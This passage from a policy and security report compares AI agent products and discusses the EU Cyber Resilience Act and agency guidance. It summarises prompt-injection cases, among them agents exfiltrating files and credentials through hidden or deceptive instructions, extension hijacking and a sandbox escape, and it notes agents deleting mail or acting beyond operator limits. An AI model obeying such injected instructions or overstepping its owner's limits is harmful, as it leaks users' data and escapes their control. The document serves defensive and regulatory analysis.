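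Users are also less able to avoid changes they don't want. In February 2026, OpenAI made Atlas's agent more persistent at tedious work, giving the example of going through hundreds of e-mails. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had caused trouble during a similar task that month. Greater persistence may be useful, but OpenAI mentioned no test in its release notes of whether it made the agent harder to stop. After OpenClaw's failed releases in April, owners could return to an older version, which customers usually cannot do when a company makes the change on its own servers.

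A company that can shut down its software remotely can take old versions out of use completely. OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says the company did not want people to keep using a browser that might no longer receive security updates. By contrast, an OpenClaw installation from January can still run with every flaw it had then. Atlas users who missed the deadline risked losing data, because bookmarks did not transfer automatically and OpenAI does not guarantee that it can recover lost data.

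Anthropic can also shut down a single Cowork session by revoking its token, without logging the user out elsewhere. None of the three companies appears to have switched off its whole agent while fixing an injection flaw.

A company that controls both the model and the program can fix a flaw in whichever is the better place. OpenAI could retrain its model, while Anthropic fixed the upload flaw in the program. OpenClaw's maintainers can change the program but cannot retrain Claude or GPT. A resistant model can still fail inside another company's product. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports a high success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, because the program automatically approved some e-mails and Teams messages.

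Companies can also measure how people use their safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied. Many of those approvals were probably correct, so the figure does not measure how many harmful actions users approved. The finding still gave Anthropic a reason to add a sandbox where routine commands could run without approval, which cut prompts by 84%.

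### What outsiders cannot see

OpenClaw has published hundreds of advisories. Atlas's release notes list 18 updates between its launch and 10 March 2026, but they contain no CVE numbers and do not mention the December security update. The difference doesn't mean Atlas had fewer flaws, because a company can protect users by fixing its own servers without publishing an advisory, and outsiders may never learn about the flaws.

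Users can remain at risk if a company fixes a security flaw without telling them. Lyons (2026) reported in *Even Claude agrees* that Anthropic had repaired two faults in Claude Code's network sandbox without a CVE or a public notice. One could have let a program inside the sandbox send passwords or source code to any server. An update stops further leaks, but someone who doesn't know about the flaw has no reason to replace a password that may already have leaked.

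Researchers also have less to work with than they did for OpenClaw, whose code, fixes and trust model are public. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* tries to work out Cowork's structure from outside, and it notes that security research on this kind of agent remains limited. Companies usually keep rejected reports private. OpenClaw does too, but it publishes its rules for rejecting them.

Companies sometimes publish more than they have to. Anthropic released the code of Claude Code's sandbox, and its May article describes several failures in detail. In one internal exercise, an employee pasted in a prompt from a deceptive email, and Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Few advisories give as much information about an agent's behavior. However, Anthropic chose which failures to describe and when, and it published the article about four months after PromptArmor's report.

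### What a preview label excuses

A preview label is fair notice that features are missing, that faults may appear in ordinary use, and that the company may change the product quickly. In its launch post, Anthropic also warned that Cowork could delete files if it misunderstood an instruction, and that the industry was still working out how to make agents safe.

The label is a poor excuse for releasing a product with a flaw that the company already knows about. Anthropic eventually fixed the flaw by checking whose account a request used, and it could have added that check before launch or blocked uploads until it was ready. The flaw was also more dangerous in the new product, because it could expose a folder of financial records, while in a chat it might expose a few files.

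The label also doesn't excuse a warning that users can't follow. Anthropic told people to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison considered this unfair to people who don't program, and PromptArmor agreed. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the injected instructions were invisible and Cowork didn't ask for approval. Anthropic accepted in its May article that an ordinary office worker should not have to judge shell commands.

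Anthropic also advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork, but its launch post suggested using it to turn screenshots into a list of expenses. The examples for the preview should have used harmless files.

A preview protects people mainly by limiting who can use the product and what it can do. By 10 February, Cowork was still called a research preview but was available on every paid plan, on Mac and Windows, so the label did little to limit the harm a serious flaw could cause.

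### Injection rates and the state of the three products

The newest published success rates for prompt injection attacks relevant to these products appear to be in Anthropic's May article. They come from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

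Repetition alone could account for the increase. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate for repeated attempts is therefore more useful than the rate for a single attempt to someone whose agent reads mail from strangers every day.

Both figures describe how a model handled a particular set of attacks, not the security of Cowork as a whole. The Microsoft case shows how much the program around the model can matter. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* cites a rate of about 1% that Anthropic reported after adding defenses. This rate does not by itself show an improvement or a worsening, because tests can differ in the attacks, the model and the number of attempts.

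OpenAI and Perplexity do not appear to have published comparable rates for Atlas and Comet. LayerX's figure of six out of six is the number of products that leaked data, so it can't be used to estimate how often an attack on Atlas or Comet would succeed.

| Product | Status in late 2026 | Recent security or privacy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Generally available since April; runs in the cloud by default | The July escape on Macs, which remains a concern for local use |
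| Comet | Still in use | A September finding about malicious extensions and a November lawsuit |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Retired on 9 August; no further updates | The June test in which it leaked data |

When Cowork left preview, Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced new controls for companies. Administrators can decide which employees may use Cowork and limit what it does in connected services, for example by letting it read but not write. They can also collect records of which files it changed and whether a person approved each action. These records partly make up for the fact that a company's own security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

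Comet's users face risks from other software in the browser as well as from web pages. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in Comet, Chrome, Edge and Opera Neon, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. On 30 November, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported a lawsuit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works as it should. The complaint does not concern prompt injection, and a court has yet to decide whether it is justified.

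OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. OpenAI has moved Atlas's agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that the desktop app's built-in browser can log in to accounts and download files. Atlas's agent could not download files at launch, so a successful prompt injection may be able to do more in the desktop app.

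## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and official guidance on agents

Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided for themselves how quickly to fix a flaw, whether to announce it and how long to support a product. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) turns many of these decisions into legal duties. It covers most software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, if it is supplied commercially in the EU. Lawmakers adopted the Act about a year before OpenClaw's first release, but this scope includes personal agents that run on the user's computer.

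### Dates and legal status

The Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. In July, the law firm Jones Day (2026) gave the same two dates. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reporting platform, which opened on schedule according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

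No amendment appears to have moved either date. The EU's law database marks the Act as changed, but the current consolidated text is dated 20 November 2024, when the Act was first published. This suggests a correction rather than a later amendment. The Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of changes to EU digital law, does not list the Act among the laws to amend, judging by the titles in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

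On 27 July 2026, the Commission also published about 80 pages of guidance. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the guidance that day, but according to an undated page on cyberresilienceact.eu, it had approved only a draft and would formally adopt it once the translations were ready. The guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities will probably follow it.

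### What the Act requires of a release

The Act requires a manufacturer to assess a product's security risks before selling it. The assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use, so a company could not rely entirely on a trust model like OpenClaw's. After internet scans found exposed gateways in early 2026, for example, a company selling the same program would struggle to argue that such exposure was unforeseeable.

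The table compares some of the duties with OpenClaw's practices. It shows what a company might have to change if it sold the program after December 2027, not what the foundation must do now.

| Subject | Duty of a manufacturer | Practice at OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Supply the product in a secure configuration | Ordinary sessions run outside a sandbox |
| Known flaws | Release without known exploitable vulnerabilities | Known malware in a dependency stops a release, but a known vulnerability does not |
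| Automatic updates | Turn on automatic security updates where applicable, and let users opt out or postpone them | Off by default when introduced in February 2026 |
| Separate fixes | Provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible | Regular releases mix the two; extended-stable mostly separates them |
| Stored data | Protect confidentiality, for example by encryption | The Secret Store is not encrypted |
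| Security review | Test and review the product's security regularly | The public release procedure requires no security review by a person |
| Disclosure | Publish each fixed flaw's severity, the affected product and the remedy | Published advisories, some without a CVE |

Some of these duties leave room for judgment. For example, a flaw in a library may not be exploitable in the finished product, so a company could sometimes release a version despite an open advisory. But a manufacturer would have trouble defending a blanket rule like OpenClaw's.

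The Act allows companies to release unfinished software for testing if they assess the risks first, meet the security requirements as far as possible, and offer the test version only for as long as they need to gather feedback. After 2027, a "research preview" label like Cowork's would therefore be a weak defense for a known flaw that the company could have fixed before launch.

### An exploited flaw, deadline by deadline

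Suppose a company in Lisbon sells a personal agent, and in March 2027 thieves use a flaw in its login check to read customers' mail. The reporting duties already apply by then:

- **Monday 1 March, 9:00.** A customer reports messages she did not send, and the company begins to investigate.
- **Tuesday 2 March, 15:00.** Engineers find the faulty check and evidence that somebody has used it. The company is now aware of an exploited flaw.
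- **Wednesday 3 March, 15:00.** The early warning is due, 24 hours after the company became aware. It goes to ENISA and Portugal's designated incident response team through the shared platform.
- **Friday 5 March, 15:00.** A fuller notification is due at 72 hours. It describes the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the company and its users can do about them.
- **Tuesday 9 March.** The company releases a fix.
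- **Tuesday 23 March.** The final report is due, 14 days after the fix. It covers the flaw's severity and impact, the update, and anything the company knows about the attackers.

The final report could be due earlier, because the Act counts the 14 days from the first "corrective or mitigating measure". If the company had told customers on 4 March that they could protect themselves by turning off remote access, the report might be due on 18 March.

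The first two deadlines depend on when the company becomes aware. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission considers a company aware once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty. A company that investigates slowly therefore gets more time to report. When the platform opened, it didn't record when companies became aware, so they need their own records to show that they reported on time.

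The manufacturer must also tell affected customers, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer takes too long, the incident response team can inform the customers itself. The Act sets no fixed deadline for repairs either. From December 2027, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay". Until then, the Act requires them to report an exploited vulnerability but not to fix it.

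A hijacked release like Cline's would probably count as a severe incident, because it puts unauthorized code on users' machines. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

These reporting deadlines don't apply to flaws that nobody has exploited. That would have excluded most of the 1,309 reports OpenClaw received by the end of April 2026, so the duty to report would have added little to its workload.

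The rules apply less clearly to prompt injection. If a hostile e-mail gets the agent past a faulty sandbox check, the company has a specific vulnerability to report. If the e-mail only gets the agent to use permissions its owner gave it, the company might argue that the program has no vulnerability. The company might still have to report a severe incident, since that category includes damage to a product's ability to protect sensitive data.

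### Companies, stewards and contributors

What people owe under the Act depends mainly on their role:

| | Company selling an agent | Open-source steward | Contributor to someone else's open-source project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Risk assessment, security requirements, documentation and CE marking | A documented cybersecurity policy | Nothing |
| Exploited flaws | Must report them | Must report them to the extent that it takes part in development | Nothing |
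| Informing users | Must tell affected users about exploited flaws and severe incidents | Only for severe incidents affecting its own development systems | Nothing |
| Support period | At least five years, or the expected period of use if shorter | None | None |
| Fines | Possible | None | None |

A company can count as a manufacturer under the Act even if its agent is free. Supplying the agent is commercial if, for example, the company uses it to make money from other services. The company's duties also cover functions that run on its own servers if the agent needs them to work.

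A steward is an organization that provides long-term support for an open-source project and plays a main role in keeping it going. The software must also be intended for commercial use, for instance as part of other companies' products. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers because they don't sell the software.

A volunteer who sends OpenClaw a fix has no duties under the Act, and neither does a company that contributes code to a project it isn't responsible for. Someone who publishes their own free agent, with no plan to make money from it, is also outside the rules for manufacturers. If they begin selling it, they take on a manufacturer's duties.

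Hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it commercially, so the operators of npm and ClawHub are not responsible as distributors for every package they carry. However, a company that sells a skill could be responsible for that skill.

### How the Act might apply to OpenClaw's foundation

OpenClaw's foundation looks most like a steward. It is a nonprofit that runs the project, employs a team and sets the release policy. Support from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Tencent doesn't make it a manufacturer, because under the Act, funding or code from companies is not enough to make a project commercial.

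The Commission's guidance takes a similar view of voluntary donations and sponsorship, according to Open Source For You. Paid enterprise editions would count as commercial, and so would requiring users to donate to get essential updates. A nonprofit's development work isn't commercial if the nonprofit spends everything left after costs on its nonprofit aims.

Several points remain undecided:

- **Whether the foundation is a steward at all.** No EU authority appears to have ruled on this. The answer depends partly on whether OpenClaw is intended for commercial use. Regular help from companies that build it into products they sell would be evidence that it is.
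- **Whether stewards must already report exploited flaws.** Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* dates this duty to September 2026. But the September date covers only the article on manufacturers' reports. The duty for stewards is in a separate article, which has no date of its own and so seems to fall under the Act's general date of December 2027.
- **Whether one answer would cover everything the foundation does.** The Eclipse Foundation's *Update to the Stewards white paper*, based on the Commission's March draft, describes a separate decision for each project and allows for dual roles. The foundation could be a steward for OpenClaw and a manufacturer for a paid product.

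The rules are clearer for a company that sells its own version of OpenClaw. It would be responsible for the whole product, including code written by OpenClaw's volunteers. If the company found a flaw in that code, it would have to report the flaw to the project and share any fix it had written.

### Five years of support and OpenClaw's one month

OpenClaw promises fixes for each extended-stable line of versions for at least one month. The Act usually requires manufacturers to provide fixes for at least five years, but that period applies to the product as a whole, so comparing the two directly would be misleading.

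After releasing a substantially changed version, a manufacturer may limit its fixes to the newest version for the rest of the five-year support period, without backporting them to older ones. Users must be able to move to the newest version free of charge and without paying to change the hardware or software they run it on. A company could therefore replace its release line every month and still meet the five-year requirement.

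Relying on customers to upgrade would work only if they could install the new versions. In April 2026, some OpenClaw owners lost their chat connections after an update, and a company in that position could not simply tell them to upgrade. It is unsettled whether hours spent repairing settings would count as an extra cost under the Act.

The five-year duty doesn't apply to OpenClaw's foundation if it is a steward or falls outside the Act. If it turned out to be a manufacturer, the duty would apply from December 2027. Until then, even with the one-month promise, owners have no legal assurance of how long the project will keep issuing fixes.

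Buyers of commercial agents will get more notice of the end of support from December 2027, when manufacturers must start stating its month and year at the time of sale. OpenAI withdrew Atlas less than ten months after launching it and gave users a month's warning.

### The burden on small projects

Open-source groups objected soon after the Commission proposed the Act in September 2022. They feared a "chilling effect" on development, according to the encyclopedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*. The final text addresses much of this objection by exempting contributors and noncommercial projects and ruling out fines for stewards. A volunteer may still need legal advice to be sure whether a project is exempt, particularly once it starts to earn money.

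Small companies have a stronger complaint, because a firm with two programmers may have to investigate an attack, write a fix and file two official notices in the same three days. The Act spares micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not for missing the 72-hour one. It also requires the national teams to run a helpdesk. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission's guidance contains 67 practical examples, but as of July the EU had not recognized any technical standard that companies could follow to show they comply.

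Under the Act, a substantial change to a product can require a new assessment. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, worried that routine security fixes could bring disproportionate paperwork, and it welcomed the final guidance for making this less likely. The Act already says that a fix which lowers risk without changing the product's purpose is not a substantial change, but new features can be, even when they arrive with a security fix. A company that added features every few days would have to keep checking whether they amounted to a substantial change, which gives it another reason to release security fixes separately.

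About 73% of German companies use open-source components, but only about half help develop them, according to Germany's computer science society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026). The society wants better support for stewards. The duty to pass on fixes should help, since companies will have to return some of their repairs to the projects they use. It could also bring more reports to maintainers who are already short of people to check them.

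The exemptions are fair to volunteers, but they may leave users of free agents with no right to secure defaults or updates under the Act. These agents can read the same mail and run the same commands as paid ones.

### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies

Governments have also issued advice that applies whether or not an agent is commercial. The three documents described here create no new legal duties.

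| Guidance | What it asks of makers | What it leaves to users |
|---|---|---|
| Joint advice of six authorities, May 2026 | Minimal permissions, a separate identity for each agent, points where a person can intervene, safe defaults and a way to roll back | Choosing low-risk tasks, limiting access, monitoring the agent and approving high-impact actions |
| Ten US practices, October 2026 | Restrict and monitor agents, prepare to stop them, keep evidence, and notify affected parties and the government | Most protection on a home installation |
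| Chinese alert on OpenClaw, March 2026 | Little directly | Securing the installation and choosing trustworthy skills |

The joint advice comes from cybersecurity authorities in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The advice is the most useful of the three for people who build agents, because it gives separate recommendations to developers, vendors and operators.

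Several official recommendations address faults like those found in OpenClaw. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises developers to stop agents from changing their own privileges, which a flaw in OpenClaw's settings had partly allowed. It also warns about programs that check permission once at startup and then keep relying on the result. The Trail of Bits audit led to fixes for a similar weakness in OpenClaw.

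The agencies tell organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out much of what people want from a personal agent, since most mailboxes contain something sensitive. The recommendation is cautious but reasonable for a government office. A person at home is unlikely to follow it, and has no security team to do the monitoring the agencies recommend.

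The US practices have a narrower purpose. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. The agencies say it may also apply to those who deploy these agents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) described it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used to test these agents.

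The practices concern agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, in breach of limits set by the operator. The agencies exclude incidents caused mainly by prompt injection, because in those cases an attacker gave the instruction. The deletion of Summer Yue's mail fits their definition better than the theft of files from Cowork. The EU's reporting rules have nearly the opposite emphasis, focusing on flaws that attackers exploit. A company could follow both and still have no clear duty to report that an agent deleted a customer's mail by mistake.

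The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objected that the US practices leave victims exposed. The agencies ask organizations to accept reports from affected outsiders and coordinate with them. But because the practices are voluntary, someone harmed by another person's agent, like the gym member who lost a place on the waitlist, can't insist on either.

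China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, issued an alert specifically about OpenClaw. It warned of weak default settings and advised users to keep the management port off the public internet, isolate the program and install skills only from trusted sources. The advice was sound in March, when many gateways were exposed and ClawHub was still removing malicious skills. But only the maintainers could make the defaults safer for everyone in the next release.
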